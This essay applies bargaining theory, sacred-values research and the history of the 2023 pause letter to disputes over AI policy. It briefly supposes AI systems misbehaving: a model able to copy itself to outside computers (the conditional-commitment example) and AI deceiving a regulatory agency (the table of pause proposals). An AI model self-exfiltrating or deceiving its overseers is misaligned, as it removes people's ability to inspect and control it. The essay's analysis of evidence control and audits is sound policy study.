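War is the most thoroughly studied failure of bargaining. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, tries to explain why wars happen even though they are costly and both sides should therefore prefer some settlement to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, presents the argument as a model in which states A and B dispute a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and a fraction d of the territory's value is destroyed. A can expect p(1 − d) from a war, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If p is 0.6 and d is 0.2, these fallbacks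 are worth 0.48 and 0.32. Any division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves both better off than war. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the value the war would destroy.

Settling a dispute over AI policy would also spare the parties lawsuits, campaign spending and years of uncertainty about the rules. Fearon notes that his puzzle doesn't apply if a party enjoys fighting for its own sake. An advocacy group that raises more money during a fight, or whose members enjoy beating people they despise, has less reason to settle.

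### A trade across issues

Suppose safety advocates want a law requiring outside audits of frontier models, and developers want a single national rule to replace differing state laws. This table uses invented numbers to show how much better or worse off each side would be than if nothing changed.

| | Safety advocates | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Audit duty alone | +8 | −3 |
| Single national rule alone | −4 | +9 |
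| Both together | +4 | +6 |

If each side can block legislation, developers veto the audit duty and advocates veto the national rule. A law that contains both measures benefits both sides, although advocates still dislike the national rule and developers still dislike audits. This trade across issues, also called logrolling, works because each side cares more about the measure it wants than about the one it concedes.

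The terms of a deal depend on each side's fallback. Suppose developers come to believe they have a three-in-four chance of getting the national rule through Congress without any audit duty. Their fallback is now worth 6.75 (three-quarters of 9), so they reject the package that gives them 6. The same prospect lowers the advocates' fallback to −3. A deal is still possible, but on worse terms for advocates. An audit half as strict would be worth +4 to advocates and −1.5 to developers. Combined with the national rule, it would leave advocates with 0 and developers with 7.5, which both would prefer to their fallbacks.

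Dislike can also prevent the original deal. Suppose advocates resent the developers so much that each point the developers gain feels to them like losing three-quarters of a point. The package gives developers 6, so advocates subtract 4.5 from their own gain of 4 and end up at −0.5. Affective polarisation leads them to reject a law they would accept on its policy content alone.

### A conditional commitment

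People who disagree about what will happen can also make a deal by using a conditional commitment, which is a promise to act if a stated and checkable event occurs. For example, a developer might promise to pause training if a test shows that its model can copy itself to outside computers.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that if the event occurred, the developer would lose 100 from the pause and an advocate would gain 100. The developer puts the chance of the event at 2% and the advocate puts it at 30%, so the developer expects to lose 2 from the promise and the advocate expects to gain 30. In return, the advocate could stop opposing a new data centre, which would leave the advocate 10 worse off and the developer 10 better off. By their own estimates, the developer comes out 8 ahead and the advocate 20 ahead. Their disagreement about the chance of the event makes this deal possible.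 If both had put it at 2%, the advocate would have expected to gain only 2 from the promise and would not have given up 10 for it.

The offer also tests whether the developer is sincere. A developer that says 2% in public but privately believes 30% expects to lose 30 in exchange for 10, so it will refuse. But a sincere developer may also refuse, because it fears that the test is badly designed or that rivals would keep training during its pause.

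The deal fails if the developer controls the evidence. When the event occurs, the developer can report it and lose 100, or keep quiet. Suppose concealment succeeds nine times in ten. The advocate's estimate of the chance of a pause then falls from 30% to 3%. This makes the promise worth only 3 to the advocate, who will not give up 10 for it. The developer may not need to lie, because it can choose easy tests, stop testing before the result is clear, or dispute what the result means.

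How well a penalty deters concealment depends on how likely detection is. Suppose an outsider detects concealment with probability q, and the developer must then pause, which costs it 100, and pay a fine F. Concealment costs q(100 + F) on average and honesty costs 100, so honesty is cheaper if F is more than 100(1 − q)/q. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine must exceed 900, but with a 50% chance it need only exceed 100. Giving inspectors better access can therefore deter concealment as much as a very large fine. The advocate should not control the evidence either, because an advocate who gains from a pause has a reason to find that the event that triggers it has occurred. The arrangement needs a third party that both sides trust, and polarised sides may not be able to agree on one.

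### Broken promises and private information

Fearon attributes most bargaining failures between rational states to commitment problems and private information. In a commitment problem, at least one party would later have an incentive to break the agreement, so the other refuses to sign. Suppose the audit package displaces state laws immediately, but audits cannot begin until an agency writes standards. Developers would already have their +9 and could lobby for weak standards. Advocates who foresaw this would expect to end up close to −4 and would refuse the deal.

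Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power make commitment problems severe. A party that is about to become much stronger cannot convincingly promise not to use its strength, so the weaker party may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states competing over AI and argues that commitment problems in particular raise the risk of pre-emptive war.

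Courts and regulators can enforce domestic bargains, whereas no authority stands above national governments to enforce international ones. But a later legislature can repeal a law, and an AI company that has by then become richer and more important to national defence would be in a stronger position to ask for repeal. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by tying the two halves of the package together, so that the states recover their powers if the audits lapse.

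Private information causes a different kind of failure. Only the developer knows what an audit would cost it. If the cost is 3, the developer has a reason to claim that it is 10, because advocates may then offer a lighter audit. Advocates know this and discount the claim, so a developer whose cost really is 10 cannot convince them and rejects a package that would leave it at −1. As Powell explains, a more generous offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves less for the side making it, so the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal.

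More communication does not always solve this, because the parties sometimes learn that they really are incompatible. Powell points out that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war after becoming surer of those aims, because it would not accept them. Knowing more about an opponent does not always end a civil war either. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew a good deal about each other's strength and resolve. Conversation between AI developers and their critics can confirm accurate fears as well as correct exaggerated ones.

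### Indivisible goods and divided coalitions

Some disputes seem to allow no middle ground. Fearon's examples are abortion and which prince should sit on a throne, although he finds neither wholly convincing. Parties can usually add money or another issue to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. Powell argues that a bargaining range exists even for an indivisible good, because fighting over it is destructive. Both sides would do better with a lottery that gave them the same odds as the fight. The real obstacle is again commitment, because the loser of the lottery might fight anyway.

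Negotiators can adjust the length of a pause in AI development, the size of the training runs it covers and the exemptions, so they don't have to choose between a total pause and none. Open weights are harder to compromise on because publication is irreversible, but a developer can delay publication or publish a smaller model.

Fearon suspects that when an issue is indivisible in practice, the cause often lies in domestic politics. In a 1988 article, the political scientist Robert Putnam explained how this can happen. In what he called a two-level game, a negotiator bargains with the other side and also has to satisfy supporters at home. The agreements those supporters would approve form the negotiator's "win-set", and a deal is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. A small win-set can be an advantage, because the negotiator can truthfully say that supporters will accept nothing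 less. But if both win-sets are small, they may not overlap.

The audit example leaves out this problem because it treats each side as a single person. Suppose half the advocates worry mainly about catastrophe. They value the audit duty at +12 and the national rule at −2, so they gain 10 from the package. The other half care mainly about consumer protection laws in their own states. They value the measures at +4 and −6, so they lose 2. The average is still +4, but a leader who needs both halves' support cannot accept the package. Exempting some consumer laws from the national rule might persuade the second group, and developers would still benefit from the package if the exemption reduced their gain by less than 6.

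In the magazine Compact, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies described a real coalition with this problem. In his account, AI splits President Trump's supporters between Silicon Valley, which wants rapid change, and families, religious believers and workers, who want protection from it. He proposed that Trump preside over a negotiation within the coalition, with a working group on technology and the family and a summit on automation that would include labour unions. Toscano wants more protection himself, so he is also arguing for his own wing to have more say. But a president who made a deal with critics outside the coalition would still have to satisfy both wings, and supporters with moral convictions about AI would be especially hard to satisfy.

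### Sacred values

The calculations above assume that people are willing to weigh their gains against their losses. People who hold a sacred value refuse to weigh it against material benefits, and Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that they find even the comparison offensive. For example, someone who can name a price for a friendship has shown that they are a poor friend.

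The researchers call an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary a taboo trade-off. In one experiment, they asked 127 students from campus political groups about routine purchases, such as food and legal services, and about purchases that American law forbids or restricts, such as votes, body organs and the right to adopt orphans. The taboo purchases provoked much more moral outrage, averaging 4.48 compared with 2.68 on an index based on seven-point scales. But libertarians hardly minded them, so what counts as taboo differs between political communities.

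In another experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether Johnny, a five-year-old, would get a liver transplant. In one version, the hospital could spend the $1 million cost on equipment and salaries instead. In the other, the only available liver could go to Johnny or to another sick boy. The researchers call this a tragic trade-off, because both options are sacred. Readers were angrier at a director who took a long time to choose between a life and money than at one who decided quickly (4.48 compared with 3.23). When the choice was between two lives, the quick decision angered them more (4.37 compared with 3.18). Even a director who chose Johnny over the money provoked more outrage if he had deliberated for a long time.

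Interest-based bargaining requires people to weigh gains against losses carefully, and doing so in public may cause offence. But *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. A pause in AI development looks like a taboo trade-off if the choice is described as one between safety and profit, but a tragic one if it is described as one between deaths from an AI disaster and deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Whether the tragic description is fair, rather than just persuasive, depends on the evidence for both kinds of death.

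The hospital and its director were invented, but *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) surveyed people with a stake in a real dispute: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises in the survey. Some, called moral absolutists in the study, ruled out any trade no matter how much it would benefit their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

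The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. Each group took part in two such experiments. The table shows one experiment from each group. All three deals would also have created a Palestinian state alongside Israel.

| | Settlers | Students | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic deal | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Palestinians give up the right to return to homes in Israel |
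| With a material benefit | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians give up their right of return, which is sacred to them | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

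The researchers designed the symbolic concessions to have no practical value. In the settlers' basic deal, for example, Israel already admitted no refugees, so the Palestinians' concession changed nothing in practice.

Adding a material benefit made participants who were not absolutists oppose the deal less, as bargaining theory predicts, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession reduced the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by about three-quarters. It did not seem to make people more confident that the deal would succeed, so they were probably responding to the gesture itself. But the deals were hypothetical, and people who are less angry about a deal may still vote against it.

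This effect does not seem to require religion. In an extract published in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reported that material offers also backfired on questions that were not religious to begin with, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. Offers of compensation made Swiss villagers less willing to accept a nuclear waste site.

Sceptics call these values "pseudo-sacred". They argue that resources are limited, so everyone must make trade-offs eventually, and that a refusal may be a way to hold out for more. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, reply that this theory can explain any refusal afterwards but predicts nothing. They cite the impoverished Lakota Sioux, who have resisted offers of hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills. There is also some evidence from *The price of your soul*, in which researchers offered people up to $100 in real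 money to sign away statements of their values. Signing did not bind anyone to act differently, yet most participants refused to sell at least some of the statements. The sum was small, although the researchers argue from the pattern of bids that a higher limit would have made little difference.

*Prestige, Pride, and Belief* cautions that the results of two brain-imaging studies of sacred values may not apply to ordinary voters, because the participants held extreme views. Most Americans do not see AI in strongly moral terms, so material offers could still work with many of them, even if such offers insult the most committed activists.

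Atran and Axelrod accept Fisher and Ury's approach but recommend dealing with sacred values early, by showing respect for the other side's values or apologising sincerely. They warn that leaving these values until last can block agreement on ordinary matters too. They cite Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, who wrote of a "psychological barrier" of suspicion and hatred between Israel and the Arabs. Sadat visited Jerusalem in 1977 as a symbolic gesture to help overcome it, and the Camp David agreement, the standard example of bargaining over interests, followed a year later.

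In AI policy, a company might publicly accept that people are entitled to refuse a technology that could kill them, and a campaigner might acknowledge that patients could die because of a pause. It is unclear whether this would soften anyone's position. In the experiments, the other side usually gave up a sacred claim of its own, and a polite press statement is unlikely to have the same effect.

### Agreement without shared reasons

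People can agree on a measure even if they disagree about the reasons for it. Sunstein, the legal scholar who studied group polarisation in Colorado, called this an incompletely theorised agreement. Two judges may disagree about why free speech matters and still agree that the police should not have broken up a particular protest. Both sides of such an agreement want the measure, whereas in a trade across issues each side accepts something it dislikes.

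In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy researchers, who seemed to be splitting into those concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with the long-term dangers of advanced AI. They recommended such agreements when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups could support more caution in publishing AI research, the first to prevent fraud and disinformation, and the second because it fears the open development of very powerful systems. They also suggested cooperation on military AI and on protecting public debate from disinformation and citizens from hidden manipulation.

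Stix and Maas support their argument with examples from other technologies. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on standards for recombinant DNA research. Experts who united against missile defences helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to influence policy. Three selected cases cannot show that unity caused the successes. The proposal also covers only people who want some kind of AI policy. Someone who wants no new rules would need to be offered something in return for agreeing.

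Stix and Maas concede that these agreements can be brittle. Two groups that support the same publication rule may fall out over the first model that worries only one of them. Agreeing early on one policy can also end a discussion that would have led both groups to prefer another. Stix and Maas regard agreement on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", as the worst outcome, because it hides the disagreement without producing a policy. In a 2025 commentary, the technology policy specialist Stacey Rolland urged politicians to build on shared goals such as preventing the misuse of AI and ensuring fair access to its benefits. Hardly anyone opposes these goals, but disputes start when a bill specifies which models it will restrict.

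### Objections to compromise

One objection to compromise is that it can hide a moral question. If a training run endangers everyone, a deal between its developer and a few advocacy groups ignores most of the people at risk. Opponents of a pause can likewise argue that a deal ignores patients who would die waiting for a cure. Defenders of compromise reply that failing to agree also has moral consequences, because current practice continues. A limited agreement also doesn't have to close the question. Campaigners who accept an audit duty this year can keep demanding a pause, as long as the deal does not forbid it. This second point is less convincing if the harm would be irreversible, because there might be no later chance to win the argument.

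Another objection is that bargaining favours the stronger party. The legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in 1984, in his case against out-of-court settlements, that poorer litigants often settle because they cannot afford to continue. In the audit example, developers obtained a lighter audit only because their prospects in Congress had improved, which had no bearing on how strict an audit should be. Fisher and Ury advised weaker parties to appeal to standards that neither side controls, such as precedent or expert norms, and to improve their fallback before they negotiate. Advocates could improve theirs by winning state laws first. Refusing to bargain would not make them stronger. If they rejected the lighter audit, they would face a three-in-four chance of getting the national rule with no audit.

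## The 2023 pause letter and the division that followed

The best-known demand for a halt to AI development is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 that called for a six-month pause. In bargaining terms, the pause was a position, and the letter's signatories had very different interests. Critics soon turned from the pause to its supporters' motives.

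### The letter and its signers

The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated material, liability for the harm AI causes, and public funding for safety research.

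Future of Life Institute staff admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the work the letter called for would take longer than six months, but they hoped a pause would help build the political will for it. They believed that the companies wanted to slow down but feared losing ground to each other, so a joint promise would relieve the pressure on all of them. They also suggested that training compute could define "more powerful than GPT-4".

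Kahn (2023) reported that the letter initially had more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The leading researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed after advising on the text, and The Decoder found three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind on the list. The institute later counted 31,810 signers.

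Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not responded to the letter, and Mollman (2023) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause. According to the Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in 2026, after security incidents.

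Most of the signers may not have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of these participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned of. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong. They and others signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" to be cautious, though he admitted that nobody could know whether it had slowed them down.

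This was a student paper without peer review, and the signers who replied may not be typical. But if early signers could reject most of the letter and still sign it, the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a pause.

### Objections of fact, interest and value

Some critics thought a pause was impossible. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) quoted Andrew Ng, who had helped launch the research group Google Brain and saw "no realistic way" to stop every team unless governments stepped in. He also thought it would set a terrible precedent for governments to pause technologies they did not understand. VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call* covered an online discussion in which Ng and Yann LeCun argued against the pause. Both had a commercial stake, since Ng ran an AI education company and LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta. Bill Gates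 and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also opposed the pause, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

Whether a pause is enforceable is a question of fact. Ng presented his dislike of government control as a prediction about innovation, but it may also reflect his values. His point about governments barely answered the institute, which had asked them to step in.

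Daniel Castro, of a think tank that receives industry funding, told Axios that a pause would delay large economic and social benefits and give China an advantage. The institute that published the letter replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. This was a reasonable factual answer, but it applied only to a short pause, and the institute had conceded that its aims would take longer.

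In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis objected that a pause would freeze OpenAI's lead product and give other companies, many of which employed signers, time to improve theirs. This is a dispute about interests. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year. A limit well below GPT-4 might have met this objection, because OpenAI's rivals could not then have used the pause to train a model that matched GPT-4.

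The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four criticised the letter on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with its call for watermarks, which they had also made, and with its view that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI. But they thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to document their training data and answer for what their products did, and they wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say.

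Their objection combined all three kinds of disagreement. It raised questions of fact about how capable the systems are and whether talk of future danger distracts from present harm. It also raised a question of interests, about who profits from the industry, and it rested on the value that the worst-off people alive today should come first. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The four overstated their case when they claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since it mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but they were right that it proposed little for workers.

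Accelerationists objected to slowing down at all. Their movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began ten months before the letter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces it to a May 2022 tweet by "Beff Jezos", the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. As The Independent describes his theory, the universe favours whatever uses the most energy, and humanity's purpose is to spread through space using ever more powerful intelligence. On this view, delay would keep people on one fragile planet. Someone who regards the growth of intelligence as good in itself has a value conflict with supporters of a pause.

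Many accelerationists also rely on a factual claim about markets, so evidence could change their minds about it. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the two sides differed mainly in whether they believed markets would keep AI aligned with human interests.

### "AI ethics" and "AI safety"

Gebru and her colleagues traced the letter to longtermism, the view that people in the far future matter as much as people alive now, and called this a dangerous ideology. They also complained that the institute's footnote listed eugenics among "potentially catastrophic" technologies, as if its harm were only potential. They wrote almost nothing about whether six months was too long or too short. Anyone defending the letter, including signers who had never been longtermists, now had to defend longtermism as well.

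*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotypes that hardened over the following months. In these stereotypes, "AI ethics" researchers care about present-day bias and inequality and blame social structures, while "AI safety" researchers care about human extinction and see it as a technical problem. Ethics researchers accused safety researchers of being a privileged, uniform group that took attention and money from urgent work. Safety researchers complained that their critics insulted them instead of arguing, and dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI without refuting it.

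These accusations resemble the devil shift, but some had a factual basis. Bristow and colleagues point out that warnings about extinction benefit AI companies, whether or not the warnings are true, by making their products seem powerful and steering regulators towards future problems. A safety researcher could accept this without changing their beliefs about the risk.

The two groups differ on how likely uncontrollable AI is and on whom to help first. But both think companies neglect responsibility, and they support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues list open letters that both had joined broad coalitions to support, including one to bring general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act and another to protect independent researchers who test AI systems. In 2024 the split did not follow party lines, because some people on both the political left and right took the risk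 of uncontrollable AI seriously and others on each side did not.

This evidence comes mostly from press articles, blogs and social media, and nobody counted how many researchers held each combination of views. However, Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with signers support it. The signers raised misinformation, lost jobs, environmental damage and "AI colonialism", concerns stereotypically associated with the ethics side. Stix and Maas had recommended agreements between the two groups in 2021, and watermarks and independent audits would have been obvious places to start.

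### "Doomers" and accelerationists

E/acc supporters chose their own label, a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Opponents applied most of the other labels. Ng complained in *Time to push back on AI pessimism* of "AI doomsayers" who had captured the popular imagination. The editorial *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* records "doomers" and "decelerationists" as names for people who want slower, more cautious development. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined TESCREAL, an acronym for seven philosophies they consider deeply flawed, including transhumanism and longtermism.

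Labelling someone implies that they hold a whole set of beliefs, when they may hold only one. Vardi signed the letter, but calling him a doomer would tell a listener nothing about his views on regulation. Ng opposed the pause without adopting Verdon's theory of the universe. The commenter on Beff Jezos called it a "smear" to say that accelerationists would accept an AI that killed everyone, and Verdon himself had said that a world with less consciousness would be worse. The labels also made it awkward to agree with anyone on the other side. Bristow and colleagues recommend becoming a "surprising validator", someone who says publicly when the other side is right, because people who hear only their own side's official view may think they are alone in their doubts.

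### Different kinds of pause

In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, so the ethics researchers' main objection did not come up. They still disagreed about what a pause would be. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, sorted the proposals roughly as follows.

| Proposal | Start and end | Main difficulty |
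|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Now, for six months or another fixed period | Companies may need that long to prepare their next large model anyway |
| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as careful developers are ahead | Nobody may recognise the moment or know the size of the lead |
| Regulatory pause | Until an agency can inspect the most advanced models | The agency may block too much, or AI may deceive it |
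| Total stop | For as long as governments can enforce it, with pressure on countries that refuse | Better methods and hardware may eventually let people train dangerous AI on a laptop |

The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander called the pause a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported, and said people had signed to show support for one of the stronger or subtler positions it compromised between.

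Some of these positions are incompatible. Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of reckless ones. Supporters of a surgical pause would save that lead until AI was nearly dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. Pausing now would waste part of it. In theory, a leading company could carry out a surgical pause alone. An anonymous researcher at a major laboratory argued for a related idea, conditional pauses, in which developers agree in advance which signs of danger would make them stop.

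David Manheim, who supported a regulatory pause, proposed an agency similar to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would approve small models quickly and test frontier models for abilities such as hacking. Alexander noted that regulators usually err by preventing too much. In his view, FDA approval keeps most medicines safe but costs so much that few new ones reach patients. A regulator that errs in this way may appeal to people who fear extinction, but it will not appeal to people who mainly want better medicine.

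Other participants opposed a pause altogether. Nora Belrose predicted that it would drive careless researchers to countries without one and that governments would start to control safety research. She also thought the decision to end the pause would become a "highly politicized culture war issue". Quintin Pope worried most about concentrated power, so he favoured rules that helped small laboratories catch up. Matthew Barnett feared that a pause might never end, as had happened with some supposedly temporary moratoria.

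Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%. But he thought that without AI, humanity had a greater than 50% chance of dying out or declining badly within a century, for example through engineered diseases. He therefore favoured short, carefully designed pauses over a permanent ban. Manheim concluded that the vast majority of the disagreements were about predictions, not values, and that many opponents had been arguing against something the supporters did not want. His first conclusion may not apply outside the debate, because the participants were mostly longtermists and forecasters who already shared many values.

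### The 2025 statement and the safety community

A vaguer statement attracted more powerful signers than the pause letter had. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined more than 350 other people in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also signed. The statement did not require signers to give anything up.

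The Future of Life Institute published a more demanding text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. Signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". By August 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, had offered the statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none had signed.

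In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) welcomed this result because it separated two groups that the 2023 statement had joined. Camp A wanted to race to superintelligence safely, and Camp B did not want to race. He associated Camp A with voluntary commitments and Camp B with binding safety standards like those for medicines. He thought most decision-makers were unaware of the difference and saw people as simply for or against AI.

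Readers objected to the question in his title. One thought it would deepen the polarisation and turn loose groups into real ones. Another rewrote the description of Camp A in a way its members might accept, saying that they try to make sure humanity builds superintelligence safely because stopping the race seems nearly impossible. This reader also proposed a third group for people who were unsure which strategy would work and wanted to support both. A third commenter called this group "fake" and accused most of its supposed members of really backing the race. Supporters of the division replied that an alliance between people who wanted to stop the race and people who did not had only hidden a disagreement on which lives depended.

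An OpenAI employee declined to sign for a more practical reason, saying that the term "superintelligence" has no agreed definition and that a ban might push companies or countries to develop it in secret. Tegmark's reply to this kind of criticism was that experts can draft the details once there is political will, as they did with laws on child pornography. Someone who had signed the 2023 statement accepted the safety condition and would have been in Camp B without the clause requiring public support. This person objected to that clause because the public had also opposed good things such as seat belt laws.

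Fear may also have kept some people in Camp A. Tegmark wrote that an employee of a leading company would have signed but for the risk to his career. Tegmark invited such people to promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did. Such a promise protects each person from being the only signer, as the institute had hoped in 2023 that a joint pause would protect each company from pausing alone. The OpenAI employee doubted that anyone there would suffer for signing.

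### Is slowing AI a sacred value?

By 2025 Barnett had co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he complained about the reaction among effective altruists. He claimed that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than its other values. His main evidence was that Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, had called him a "sellout and traitor".

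The replies on the Effective Altruism Forum gave his claim only limited support. Several people thought Elmore's attack was unreasonable and said she did not speak for them. Others shared her anger, but many of them were upset because they felt a former ally had betrayed their trust, which people can feel without holding anything sacred. Barnett and a co-founder had worked at Epoch, a research organisation with funders concerned about AI risk, and these critics felt he was now using what he had learned there to speed AI up. Barnett denied misusing any grant and had argued against slowing AI for years.

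A better test is whether people will weigh slowing AI against other goods. Most participants in the 2023 debate did so at length. A community that held a pause sacred would have been unlikely to invite Belrose and Barnett to argue against one. But people who enjoy such debates may be unusual, and some activists are less willing to compromise. To find out how common that unwillingness is, researchers would have to offer effective altruists trades, as Ginges and colleagues did with Israelis and Palestinians.

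In *Winning the power to lose*, Grace (2025) disputed the view that supporters and opponents of faster AI development are rivals for power. She thought that most accelerationists wanted what everyone else wanted but were wrong about the danger. "We all benefit from not being dead," she wrote. If she is right about the danger, accelerationists who win the political fight will be harmed along with everyone else.

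Barnett replied that he often disagreed with people about values too. For example, he asked how bad it would be if a delay to AI also delayed medical technology that could have saved people's ageing parents. A reader, Logan Riggs, tried to calculate an answer. About 1% of the world's people die each year, so if AI could prevent those deaths, a year's delay would mean that about 1% of the people now alive would die. The delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Riggs put that chance at about 10%, so he would accept a year's delay that cut it to 8%. The first person to reply pointed out that Riggs had left out people not yet born, and showed none of the outrage that a taboo trade-off provokes.

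Better forecasts would not settle the disagreement over the delay, because people also differ on how much future generations matter. If everyone agreed that the delay would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.5%, then by Riggs's calculation it would lead to twice as many deaths as it prevented. Someone who counted all the future generations that extinction would prevent could still think the delay worthwhile. Barnett gives those generations less weight because they might never exist, and he does not particularly favour future humans over future AIs. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes a similar case, that the replacement of humanity by AI would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive now but would not remove everything of value from the future.

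Grace's account therefore fits some accelerationists better than others. One commenter thought more intelligence was good "up to the point where there is only intelligence", which is close to what safety advocates fear. But even people who want AI as fast as possible have a reason to avoid a serious accident. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a joke post, suggests that accelerationists should accept safety measures now because a disaster could turn the public against AI for decades, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power. One reader understood the joke but still agreed that e/acc would do better to accept a slowdown.

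## Structured talks between opponents

Most of the argument over the pause letter took place in articles, posts and comment threads, where people write for their own side as well as for their opponents. Some people have tried to create better conditions for discussion by giving opponents weeks to talk, asking them to write a text together, or using a mediator to look for wording that everyone could accept. The results give some idea of whether talking brings opponents closer, and whether their remaining disagreements are about facts or values.

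### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that ran in April and May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied taboo trade-offs, co-wrote the paper.

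The institute recruited 22 people. The eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

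| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (before the talks) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (after the talks) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

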